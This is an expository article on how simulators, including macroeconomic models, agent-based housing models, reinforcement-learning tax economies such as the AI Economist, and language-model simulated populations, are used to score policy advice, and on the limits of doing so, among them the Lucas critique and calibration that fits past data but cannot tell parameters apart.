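# Simulated economies, agent-based models and simulated populations as scorers of policy advice

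## How a simulator is used to score advice

Governments and firms often act on advice that nobody can check afterwards. A finance ministry that adopts one tax reform does not find out what the rejected reform would have done, so it cannot compare the advice with a known answer. A common substitute is a simulator, a model that takes a policy or decision as input and returns a predicted outcome. Analysts run each option through the simulator and treat its output as the correct answer, or proxy ground truth. The adviser (a person, an institution or an AI system) scores well by recommending the option with the best predicted outcome. By the early 1970s economists were routinely comparing policies this way with statistical models of whole economies. Epidemiologists, budget offices and business schools have their own versions, and since about 2023 researchers have also built simulated populations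 out of language models.

### A simulated public for Canada's AI strategy

In June 2026 the Canadian government published *AI for All*, a national strategy that promises free AI training for everyone and aims to have 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12.2% in mid-2025. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, used simulated adults to study how people with different skills might respond to it. They drew 3,200 records from the Canadian part of an international survey of adult skills, turned each into a short profile with details such as age, schooling, work, health and use of digital devices, and had the language model GPT-5-mini answer in character. Each simulated adult used a six-point scale to rate how much they supported each of 20 policies from the strategy, how well it would improve AI literacy among Canadian adults, and how likely it was to benefit them personally.

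Nearly all ratings of support (99.5%) fell in the upper half of the scale, compared with 56.4% of ratings for personal benefit and 35.9% for literacy.

Das and colleagues do not use these ratings to score advice, and they say the ratings are not estimates of public opinion. If someone did use them to score advice, the result would depend on which rating they chose. Suppose an adviser had told Ottawa to put consumer privacy reform first. Privacy reform ranks first on personal benefit, at 98.5%, but twelfth on literacy, at 10.7%, where free introductory AI education ranks first. The support rating cannot separate good advice from bad, because eleven of the 20 policies, including privacy reform, score 100% to one decimal place.

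A good score should show that the recommended policy would do better than the alternatives on an outcome the government cares about. The Canadian ratings don't show this, because they record opinions about policies rather than the policies' results. Das and colleagues leave the comparison with human answers to future work. At first look, polls of real Canadians agree with some of the ratings and not others. CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) cites a Leger poll in which 85% wanted governments to regulate AI tools, which fits the unanimous simulated support for privacy and online-safety laws. But Western Standard's *POLL* describes an Angus Reid survey from shortly before the strategy's release in which 70% wanted Ottawa to proceed carefully rather than spend aggressively on AI in public services. In the simulation, 99.2% of ratings supported faster AI adoption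 in federal services. The simulated adults read a description that promised privacy standards and human oversight, while the poll asked people to choose between caution and spending. Because the questions differ, the mismatch proves little, but anyone relying on the score would still want it explained.

### Why policy advice has no answer key

Canada will carry out only one AI strategy, so no survey can measure the counterfactual, which is what business adoption would have been in 2034 under a different strategy or none. Adoption will probably rise whatever the government does, as software gets cheaper and competitors take it up, though a recession could reduce it. Even if adoption reaches 60%, the strategy's treatment effect (the outcome with the strategy minus the outcome without it) could be most of the rise or almost none of it.

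A government can sometimes assign a programme to people or towns at random and estimate the treatment effect directly, but often it cannot. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked with a university's emergency planners, who cannot run field experiments for ethical and practical reasons and have too few past emergencies to generalise from.

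*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,233 laws and other policy instruments, including 679 human-annotated cases, to test whether language-model simulations can predict which measures pass, whom they affect, and whether each affected group gains or loses. Comparing predictions with the historical record is a real check on a simulator, but it cannot show whether a different bill would have served people better. Even this limited check is uncommon. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that used language-model agents, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone for validation.

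### The scoring procedure

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, set out the standard procedure in 1976 in order to attack it. His general model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ holds the policy settings and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers describing how people behave. Calibration means choosing $\theta$ so that the model's output matches past data. Scoring then goes as follows.

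1. State the options, normally including "do nothing". An option that nobody lists cannot win.
2. Run each option in the simulator from the same starting point. Because the shocks are random, analysts usually run each one many times and average.
3. Measure an outcome. Lucas's example is a discounted sum, $\sum_t \beta^t u(y_t, x_t, \varepsilon_t)$, in which $u$ is how good a period is and $\beta$, a number below one, gives later periods less weight.
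4. Rank the options on that measure.
5. Recommend the top option or, if an adviser has already spoken, mark the advice by whether it matches the top option or by how far it falls behind.

The third step involves a lot of judgement, and a bad measuring instrument can make the score useless even when the simulator runs exactly as intended. Das and colleagues also paired simulated adults who disagreed about a policy, had them discuss it in 1,533 dialogues, and tried to measure whether their views changed. One text classifier showed no change in support for 98.4% of speakers, and another showed none for 86.2%. A language model coded each speaker's overall stance in a subset of the dialogues and rated 576 of 830 speakers as more supportive at the end than at the start. Both classifiers had also labelled every opening turn as supportive, including turns from speakers chosen because they had rated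 their own support as low.

Li and colleagues object to the fourth step, at least for emergencies, because they think simulations of rare and unpredictable events are better for exploring what might go wrong than for ranking actions by predicted outcome. Their own simulation of a campus gathering, which grew to 13,000 agents, shaped volunteer training and evacuation procedures without producing a forecast. That seems a sensible use of such a model, but it doesn't score the adviser.

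### Level, effect and ranking accuracy

Write $V(p)$ for the real value of option $p$ and $S(p)$ for its simulated value. Then

$$S(p) = V(p) + e(p)$$

where $e(p)$ is the simulator's error on that option. In a real decision, people observe $V$ for at most the one option they choose, so most of the errors stay unknown.

A simulator can be accurate in different senses. Level accuracy means correctly estimating $V(p)$ itself. Effect accuracy means correctly estimating the change an option causes, usually compared with doing nothing. Ranking accuracy means putting the options in the right order. The invented figures below show the percentage of businesses using AI some years after a government chooses between subsidised loans, free expert advice and no programme.

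| Option | Real value | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 40 | 52 | 40 | 41 |
| Subsidised loans | 46 | 58 | 43 | 48 |
| Free expert advice | 50 | 62 | 45 | 47 |

Simulator X overestimates adoption by 12 points in every case, but its effects (6 points for loans, 10 for advice) and its ranking are correct. Simulator Y halves both effects but keeps the order. Simulator Z has the most accurate levels, never more than 3 points out, but is the only one that ranks the wrong option first. A government that followed it would choose loans and get 4 points less adoption than it would have with advice.

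Subtracting one option from another shows why:

$$S(p) - S(q) = [V(p) - V(q)] + [e(p) - e(q)]$$

An error common to all options, like X's 12 points, cancels out in the second bracket, leaving only the differences in error between options. If $p$ is the better option, the simulator ranks it above $q$ only when $e(q) - e(p)$ is smaller than the real gap $V(p) - V(q)$. For Z, with advice as $p$ and loans as $q$, the errors differ by 5 points and the real gap is 4, so Z wrongly ranks loans above advice.

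So a simulator that gets the sizes of effects wrong can still lead to the right choice in some decisions, but not in all. Suppose the expert advice costs as much as 7 points of adoption are worth. It is worth buying because it actually raises adoption by 10 points, but Simulator Y predicts a rise of only 5, which would not justify the cost. When options have costs, the right choice depends on the size of their effects as well as their ranking. And an adviser who searches through many options for the highest $S(p)$ will tend to pick one whose score is inflated by $e(p)$.

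In the Canadian simulation, a language model that overrated every policy equally would not change the ranking until ratings piled up at the top of the scale, which is roughly what happened with support. Errors that vary by policy would be worse. The profiles stated how much each person used digital technology, and Das and colleagues concede that the lower benefit expected by people with low use may partly reflect the model's assumptions about that label. If the model exaggerates their disadvantage, policies that depend on digital access will lose more points than others. Comparisons with real people can expose both sorts of error. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with a real deliberative poll, in which people give their opinions before and after discussing an issue. Agents built from real participants' records did not match those participants'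 opinions in the first wave, which is an error in the level of opinion. The agents also discounted arguments attributed to their peers, which casts doubt on any simulated change of mind.

### The families of simulator

In an economy of learning agents, each simulated worker or firm receives a numerical reward, such as income minus the effort of earning it, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise that reward. The analyst changes the tax schedule, retrains the agents, and measures total income and how equally the agents share it. The agents' behaviour under the new policy comes from this training rather than from past data.

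Rule-based agent models also simulate individuals, but the modeller writes the rules for their behaviour. A household might spend a fixed share of its income, and a firm might raise prices when stocks run low. Unemployment or inflation then results from the interactions of thousands of these agents. Li and colleagues point out that fixed rules work poorly for ambiguous situations and social relationships, and that accuracy often depends heavily on parameters the user has to set.

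The simplest epidemic models track how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. New infections depend on how often these groups meet, so a school closure enters the model as a cut in contacts. The size of that cut is often an assumption. The output is a count of cases, hospital beds or deaths.

In a business game, a manager, a student team or an AI system runs an imaginary company, often in competition with other players. Each round, the player sets prices, production and advertising, and the game uses equations for demand and cost to calculate sales and profit. The score is the profit or the company's value at the end of the game. Many of these games are made for teaching, and their equations don't have to describe a real market.

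Legislatures rely on official budget models to score bills. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates how a bill would change public spending and revenue over several years, compared with a baseline in which current law continues. This score carries more political weight than most simulated numbers because a bad one can stall a bill or force its sponsors to rewrite it.

A simulated respondent, as in the Canadian study, is a language model instructed to answer as a person with given characteristics. Researchers call it a digital twin when the profile comes from detailed data on one real individual. Simulated respondents are cheap, and researchers can ask them about any policy they can describe in words, without writing equations. The answers are usually stated opinions, and a person who has a favourable opinion of a training course may still not enrol in it.

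### The Lucas critique

Every simulator assumes that something about people stays fixed, and a policy may change it. *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (Sargent 1980) illustrates this problem with an example from American football, where a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough to keep it. In the example, the Houston Oilers almost always punt (kick the ball away) on fourth down when they are in their own half, so someone who knew nothing about the game could predict next week's fourth downs from last season's. If the league allowed six downs, Houston would stop punting on the fourth, and predictions based on the old record would go from almost always right to wrong.

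Lucas's argument is similar. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise decisions that people made under the old policy, given what they expected. A new policy changes what they expect, so $\theta$ depends on the policy. A simulator that keeps $\theta$ fixed therefore makes an error whose size varies with the option, so the error does not cancel when the options are compared.

It can be large. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new machinery, and the leading method of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated any such credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to lapse next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas took a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts one year. Switching it on raises the capital stock that firms want by more than the Hall-Jorgenson method implies, in the ratio

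$$\frac{1 + r + (a - b)(1 - \delta)}{r + \delta}$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital (0.14), $\delta$ the rate at which machinery wears out (0.15), $a$ the chance that an absent credit appears next year (1/5) and $b$ the chance that a current one continues (0). The ratio comes to about 4.5. Lucas allowed that it would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust. Even so, an adviser choosing between a permanent and a temporary credit of the same size would have got the same predicted boost for both.

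Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast well over the short term, but he argued that this success is no evidence about policies nobody has tried. Sargent adds that standard models built in the late 1960s failed to predict the effects of the large deficits and rapid money creation of the 1970s. Neither man thought prediction hopeless. Lucas expected that economists could estimate responses to a stable, well-understood policy rule, because people and modellers would then share a view of what was coming. He thought no model could predict responses to arbitrary, unannounced measures.

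A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a simulator can score advice well. A held-out test, which compares the simulator with data not used to build or calibrate it, gives stronger evidence, especially if the data come from a real policy change that gave people a reason to behave differently. The critique also matters more for some policy options than for others. Houston's old record would still predict its punting after a rule change that didn't affect its reasons for punting, and a small adjustment to a familiar programme may barely change $\theta$.

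## Simulated economies in which the agents learn

One way to meet Lucas's objection is to give simulated people a goal instead of fixed habits and let them relearn how to behave under each policy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) tried this with income tax. It simulated a small economy of workers who learn, and trained another program, the planner, to set their tax rates. The planner acts as the policy adviser, and the simulated economy scores its advice.

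### The workers' economy

Four workers move around a map collecting wood and stone. A worker who spends one unit of each builds a house and receives coins for it, from 11.3 coins for the least skilled of the four to 22.2 for the most skilled. Workers can also trade wood and stone with one another by posting the prices they would pay or accept. Every move, harvest, trade and house adds to a running total of labour. A worker's utility, the quantity it learns to raise, is

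$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the worker's coins after tax, $L$ is the labour so far, and $\eta$ is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. The reward at each step is the change in $u$.

A game lasts 1,000 steps and has ten tax periods. At the start of each period the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, whose boundaries copy the 2018 US federal schedule at one coin per $1,000. At the end of the period the tax goes into a pot, which the workers share equally, so a worker with income $z_i$ keeps

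$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} T(z_j)$$

where $T$ is the tax due and $N$ the number of workers. The planner can observe incomes but not skill, much as a real tax authority knows what people earn but not what they could have earned.

The workers' programs start with no knowledge of the game. After training, low-skilled workers mostly gather and sell materials, and the most skilled worker buys them and builds. Zheng and colleagues count this specialisation as support for the simulation. The support is fairly weak, since many wrong models of an economy would also produce specialisation.

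The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity:

$$\text{welfare} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}\right) \times \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

The Gini index measures inequality, so the first factor is 1 when all workers have the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. In the journal version, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) call the game Gather-Trade-Build and add a second objective, $\sum_i \omega_i u_i$, with each weight $\omega_i$ proportional to $1/C_i$. They describe this objective as utilitarian, although it gives poorer workers more weight and a plain utilitarian sum would weight everyone equally.

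### Training workers and planner together

The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Training both at once is unstable because changes in taxes alter the workers' rewards, and changes in how much they work alter the planner's reward. High random taxes early on are especially harmful, because workers who have not yet learned to earn much find that work doesn't pay and stop trying.

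In 2020 the team therefore trained the workers without taxes first. They then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%, and kept some randomness in the planner's choices so that it would continue exploring. Zheng and colleagues later found that a planner that started learning too soon failed to improve, partly because badly adapted workers distorted its reward. For the same reason, when such an economy is used to score advice, a tax schedule's score means little until the workers have adapted to that schedule.

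### The reported gains

The strongest rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on the next coin earned at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}$$

Here $G(z)$ measures how much the planner cares about people earning more than $z$, and $\alpha(z)$ compares the amount of income near $z$ with the number of people above it. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage rise in income when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. Rates should be lower where people respond more strongly to tax. The formula assumes that one person's response doesn't affect anyone else's income.

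After training, Zheng and colleagues reported these results.

| Tax system | Coins produced | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 3,285 | 39% | 1,278 |
| US federal, 2018 | 2,656 | 48% | 1,261 |
| Saez formula | 2,759 | 52% | 1,435 |
| AI planner | 2,907 | 57% | 1,664 |

The AI planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. The US tax schedule scored slightly lower than no taxes at all, which is a reason to be careful about treating these results as advice on tax policy. Taxes in the simulation only fund transfers between four workers.

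The planner's gain over the Saez formula was smaller in the journal version. With four workers, the gain was 12% on equality times productivity and 8% on the utilitarian measure. With ten, it was 8.6% and 2%. Part of the drop may come from a stronger Saez baseline. In 2020 the team estimated the elasticity from the workers' past incomes and tax rates, whereas in 2022 they searched for the value that made the formula perform best. A regression puts the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3. Trade explains much of the difference between these values. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, so poorer workers who never reach that bracket earn less.

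Zheng and colleagues also ran a simpler economy of 100 workers who each choose once how much to work. The Saez formula's assumptions hold there, and the planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula gives. This is good evidence that the training method can find the best policy in a simulator, but not that the simulator resembles a real economy.

The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high-income and low-income periods. They paid less than they would have on a steady income with the same average. This strategy reduces tax when the rate falls at higher incomes, as it did in parts of the AI and Saez schedules. It did not appear under the US schedule, where rates only rise. Nobody had programmed it, and a model with a fixed elasticity would probably not have produced it. But the workers could not hide income, as real people sometimes do, because the game has no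 such action.

### What learning does about the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because workers adapt to each policy. The alternating incomes show that this is partly right.

The agents learn how to behave, but the designers still chose how much workers value money, how tiring each action is, how skilled each worker is, and which 50 actions a worker can take. They roughly tuned the skill and effort settings to make incomes resemble the US distribution, so the resemblance can't count as a test of the simulator's accuracy. If a higher top tax rate leads real people to train less, emigrate or turn their salary into company profits, a simulator with fixed skills and no such actions will misjudge high-tax options more than low-tax ones, which is the kind of error Lucas had in mind.

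Another problem is that the score describes a population that has fully adjusted to the tax, because the workers practise over hundreds of millions of steps. A real government also has to deal with the years in which people are still adjusting.

The recommended taxes also depend heavily on the setting. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training in the same setting, the typical distance between the resulting tax schedules was 0.15, compared with 0.57 between settings that differed in the map, the number and position of workers, or the planner's objective. Anyone who wanted advice for a real country would first have to know which setting resembled it. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use.

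### Human players under the AI's taxes

In 2020 the team also tested AI-designed taxes on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Groups of four played the game under no taxes, the US schedule, Saez rates and an AI schedule, in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game for the human test. They removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough, counted only building as labour, and cut the bracket boundaries to a third because people earned less than the trained workers. They also replaced the adaptive planner with one fixed schedule that had performed about as well as the Saez rates in games among AI workers, so the 16% gain was not tested with people.

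In the first batch, with 58 players and 51 usable games, the AI schedule again did about as well as Saez on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of 60 usable games, the AI schedule scored 42 on average utility weighted towards poorer players, significantly higher than the other three systems, the best of which scored 37.

This is encouraging because people behaved quite differently from the AI workers. For example, they often blocked one another from reaching wood and stone, which the AI workers did not learn to do. However, the team dropped 14 of 125 games because they produced fewer than 1,000 coins, taking the low output as a sign of lost connections or absent players. This is worrying because production is half of the score, and if a tax made people give up, the rule could have removed the evidence.

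### The COVID-19 version

Several of the same researchers then built a version with real data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the United States from March 2020. The learning workers became 51 state-level governments (including Washington, D.C.), each choosing how strict its public health restrictions should be. The planner became the federal government, which chose payments of up to $55 per person per day. Each government maximised

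$$F = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)E$$

where $H$ is a health index based on deaths, $E$ an economic index based on output, and $\alpha$ the weight on health. The team set each $\alpha$ to the value that made the government's actual policies look best.

They fitted the model to data up to November 2020, used December to check the fit, and compared its output with events up to April 2021. Given the policies that governments actually followed, simulated deaths and unemployment tracked the real curves well. This held-out test checks the levels of deaths and unemployment under those policies, and is much weaker evidence of what would have happened under others.

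The AI policies imposed stricter closures at the start and reopened faster. In the simulator they led to considerably fewer deaths, higher average unemployment and 4.7% more federal welfare. Payments under them totaled only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. The recommended amount depends heavily on how much weight the federal government's objective gives to health relative to the economy, and data on infections or jobs cannot settle which weight is right. When Trott and colleagues made that weight four times as large, payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

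The team also varied how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions, and the AI policies kept their lead unless both responses changed a lot. This tests whether the result depends on the exact numbers used, but it doesn't test the model's equations. The model assumes that the virus has a single variant, that nobody catches it twice, that vaccinated people are fully immune, and that federal payments make states more willing to close businesses.

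Only the governments learn in this version. Residents are again modeled with equations, and the team used 2020 data to estimate how their unemployment depends on restrictions. The Lucas critique therefore applies fully to them.

### Democratic AI

A group led from the AI company DeepMind instead copied its agents' behaviour from people. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, players receive coins and choose how many to put into a common fund. One player always receives 10 coins a round, while the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund then grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule sets each player's share.

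The researchers recorded people playing, then trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They used reinforcement learning to find the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. They tested the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. Then 2,508 new participants played under the AI's rule and one of three rival rules, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money.

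| Rival rule | How it pays | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half their coins. Its lead over that rule disappeared when endowments were most unequal. It won 47.4% of votes in that condition, with no reliable difference between the two. The liberal egalitarian rule had also been the hardest of the three rivals to beat in simulations with virtual players, so in this case the simulations correctly predicted the strongest rival before the new vote.

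In another experiment that bears directly on the AI Economist, Koster and colleagues trained a second redistribution rule on "rational" players, which learned to maximise their own winnings instead of imitating people. When 736 new participants compared the two rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitated humans. With unequal endowments, the rational version favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richest one soon stopped contributing, and everybody lost out. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well. Self-interested learning agents were therefore an adequate stand-in for people when endowments were equal but not when they were unequal, and human data were needed to show this.

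In later work on a shared pool of resources, the same researchers again trained a planner on simulated players that imitated people, then tested it with new people. The planner gave more when the pool was fuller and temporarily gave less to players who kept what they received. Human groups ended up with more under the planner than under the comparison rules.

Researchers can run every rule in these experiments on comparable groups, which they can't do with tax policy, so they can tell whether the simulator's advice was good. The comparison tests how well the simulator predicts behaviour in that game. In the investment game, for example, players receive coins each round without having to earn them. A rule can therefore discourage sharing but not earning, and the effect of taxes on earning is the central problem of income tax. Players also can't emigrate, save for old age or lobby for a different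 rule, and they vote after trying both options. I would trust a national result more if the same method had also predicted the effects of a real tax change.

### Households made from language models

Karten and colleagues' *LLM Economist* (2025) keeps the planner and the tax brackets but replaces the trained workers with language models. Each worker has a persona based on US census statistics and decides how much to work, while another language model proposes tax rates and revises them in response to the results. With up to 100 workers, the planner's rates produced higher welfare than the Saez rates. As in the AI Economist, the comparison takes place inside the simulation. Matching the census on income and demographics doesn't show that the workers respond to a tax as people would.

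For *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Hong Kong, created 500 million synthetic household profiles from survey data and trained several models to choose between financial options on a household's behalf. Separate accounting software then calculates the household's cash, debt and spending. On survey answers kept out of training, their main model was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

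Decision models return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text, which may help them reproduce the variety in human responses. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten decision models with eight language models on a spending survey, economic games and a labour-market field experiment. The best decision models came closer to the spread of human responses in all three, but they were worse at matching the most common response in the games.

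The Hong Kong households don't relearn their behaviour when a policy changes, and no prices or wages respond to their choices. Their behaviour can also be odd. In one simulation, 12 million households could borrow to make a large purchase, and Li, Wang and colleagues raised both its price and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. All 2.4 million households whose decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase at both levels. In a smaller set of scenarios, raising the purchase goal and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the model was given the scenarios in English, and by 1,194 yuan when it was given them in Chinese.

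The closest thing to a policy test uses China's income tax cut of October 2018. The researchers simulated the spending of 1,060 real urban households from September to December, added it to eight months of each household's earlier spending, and compared the total with what the household actually spent that year. Average annual spending was 99,301 yuan. The tax cut was worth about 221 yuan per household over the simulated months.

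| Method | Average error (yuan) | Predicted average spending | Simulated effect of the tax cut on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays the same | 52,421 | not reported | none |
| Rational optimiser | 53,128 | 92,840 | +250 |
| Smaller language model | 53,990 | 90,544 | +503 |
| Larger language model | 51,312 | 79,746 | −904 |

The larger language model has the lowest average error, about 2% below that of assuming no change, so someone choosing a simulator by its fit to individual households would pick it. But it underestimates average spending by almost 20%, and its households respond to a 221-yuan gain by spending 904 yuan less.

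The study can't show which simulated effect is closest to the truth, because it has no measured treatment effect for comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues report only that households that stood to gain more from the tax cut had weaker spending growth, and other differences between the households could explain this association. They also couldn't rule out that some of the 1,060 households were in the data used to develop the models.

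## Agent-based policy models and their tests against historical data

Central banks were testing policies on simulated households well before anyone built such households from language models. In most of these agent-based models, households follow written rules, such as how much to spend on a home, instead of learning by trial and error.

### A mortgage cap in the Bank of England's housing model

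In October 2014 the Bank of England told mortgage lenders that no more than 15% of their new loans could be 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. Baptista, Farmer and colleagues (2016), in *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market*, built a simulator to study rules of this kind. It has 10,000 households, each representing 2,700 real ones. A single bank makes all the loans, and a central bank sets the lending rules. Each step of the simulation is one month.

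A household that needs a home first decides how much it wants to spend:

$$p = \frac{4.5\,y\,e^{\varepsilon}}{1 - 0.08\,g}$$

Here $y$ is yearly income, $\varepsilon$ is a random number that makes some households keener than others, and $g$ is the house price growth the household expects. Households expect prices to grow half as fast as they did over the past year.

The household then compares the yearly cost of renting, plus about 9% for the drawbacks of being a tenant, with the cost of owning. The cost of owning is a year's mortgage payments minus the expected rise in the home's value. If the two costs are equal, the household has a 50% chance of deciding to buy. If owning looks £3,500 cheaper, the chance is 73%. So when prices have been rising, more households try to buy, and prices rise further.

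The bank sets the largest loan a household can have:

$$q = \min\left(\frac{b\chi}{1-\chi},\;\; y\psi,\;\; y_d\,\nu\,\frac{1-(1+i)^{-N}}{i}\right)$$

The first limit depends on the household's savings $b$ and on $\chi$, the largest share of the price that a loan may cover (90%). The second is income multiplied by $\psi$, where $\psi$ is 6 when the central bank sets no cap. The third keeps monthly payments below a share $\nu$ (half) of disposable income $y_d$, given the monthly interest rate $i$ and $N$ payments over 25 years.

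An invented household earns £40,000 a year, takes home £2,500 a month and has saved £30,000. At a mortgage rate of 3%, the three limits are £270,000, £240,000 and about £264,000, so it can borrow up to £240,000. If prices have been flat and its random number is zero, it wants to spend £180,000, and none of the limits affects it. If the central bank then caps loans at 3.5 times income, the household can borrow at most £140,000 and bids £170,000 instead, unless the lender gives it one of the exempt loans.

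Each month the model matches every buyer with the best home on sale within that buyer's budget. When several buyers want the same home, the seller raises the price in steps of 0.75% and sells to a randomly chosen buyer who can still afford it. Homes that don't sell stay on the market, and some sellers cut their price. About 4% of households also buy homes to let. Half of these investors give equal weight to rent and capital gains. The other half give 90% of the weight to capital gains, so they tend to buy when prices are rising and sell when prices are falling.

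In the policy experiment, the central bank capped loans at 3.5 times income and exempted 15% of new mortgages. Baptista and colleagues chose 3.5 for illustration, so the run does not reproduce the real limit. House price growth varied less under the cap, with its standard deviation falling from 1.21 to 1.09, or about 10%. Many loans bunched just below the cap. Lending to buy-to-let investors rose by 7.7%, because the cap applied only to people buying a home to live in.

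An adviser who had recommended this cap would get credit for a calmer housing market, but the score would not include any effect on defaults. Households in the model that cannot pay their mortgage receive free cash until they can, so nobody defaults, although preventing defaults is one of the main reasons for capping loans. The score also excludes the effect on families who can no longer buy, because the model has no measure of welfare.

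The result also depends heavily on how households form expectations. When Baptista and colleagues set expected price growth to zero, booms and busts almost disappeared. There is evidence that people extrapolate from last year's prices, but the team took the figure of one half from a suggestion by the economist John Muellbauer rather than estimating it.

### How central banks use these models now

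*Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the housing model for Denmark, Italy and Spain, and a newer one for the UK. *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model* (Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues, 2022) uses that UK version to follow the effects of loan limits on separate groups, such as first-time buyers and renters. Across these studies, limits on loans dampen the cycles in lending and prices, and first-time buyers are affected most. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent models, because these models descend from the same one and share many of its rules. An error in one model's rule for expectations may therefore be present in all of them.

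The Hungarian central bank's model is the largest, covering all four million households in the country. The bank has used its housing model to study limits on loans, financial support for buyers and the effect of higher utility bills. The Bank of England used its own housing model, together with other evidence, in a 2023 analysis of risks from the buy-to-let market.

Some of this work comes close to scoring advice. Borsos and colleagues report on a Hungarian model of supply chains that compares ways to cut carbon emissions by 20%. In the model, targeting the largest emitters would reduce jobs by 28% and output by 33%, while the best strategy would reduce each by 2%. Advice to start with the largest emitters would therefore score very poorly. However, these figures come from the model alone and depend on how easily firms in it can replace a supplier that has closed.

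Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, count housing markets among the areas of finance where agent-based models have achieved most. According to Borsos and colleagues, they also divide models by ambition. The least ambitious reproduce a few general patterns, the middle group match national statistics, and the most ambitious use data on individuals to set how simulated people behave. Only the last two kinds produce numbers that a government could sensibly use to score advice, and both need a lot of calibration.

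### Calibration, and why a good fit can mislead

Baptista and colleagues set each rule directly from data where they could. For example, they took the size of price cuts from property listings, and the link between income and savings from a survey of household wealth. For rules without suitable data, they adjusted the parameters until the simulated market agreed with the average values of housing indicators that the Bank of England monitors. They consider this method less desirable because it is approximate and relies on the modeller's intuition.

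A more formal version makes the search automatic. Let $m$ be a list of observed statistics, such as average price growth and its standard deviation, and let $m^{sim}(\theta)$ be the same statistics from a simulation with parameters $\theta$. Calibration chooses

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\left[m - m^{sim}(\theta)\right]^{\top} W \left[m - m^{sim}(\theta)\right]$$

where $W$ is a table of weights that says how much each mismatch matters. With a single statistic, this is just the squared difference between the model and the data. The search can take a long time, because every $\theta$ tried needs many runs. Researchers at Italy's central bank have released free software that uses machine learning, among other methods, to speed up the search.

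The formula returns a best-fitting set of parameters, but other sets may fit just as well. Suppose that the volatility of house prices is

$$V = 0.4 + a + b$$

where $a$ is the part that comes from investors chasing rising prices and $b$ the part that comes from ordinary buyers doing the same. Past volatility was 1.2. Every pair of values that adds up to 0.8 then fits the past perfectly. The government is choosing between a loan cap, which would halve $b$, and a tax on investors, which would halve $a$.

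| Parameters | Past volatility | With loan cap | With investor tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ = 0.2, $b$ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $a$ = 0.6, $b$ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The loan cap is the better policy under the first pair of values, and the investor tax is better under the second. A modeller who happened to find the first pair would give a lower score to an adviser who recommended the tax, and the score would seem justified because the model fit the data perfectly.

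More years of the same data would not help, because they would only confirm that $a$ and $b$ add up to 0.8. The modeller needs a statistic that depends on only one of them. For instance, volatility in towns with no investors would be 1.0 with the first pair of values and 0.6 with the second. If no such data exist, the modeller can simulate each policy with every set of parameters that fits reasonably well. If the same policy does best every time, the choice between policies doesn't depend on which set is right.

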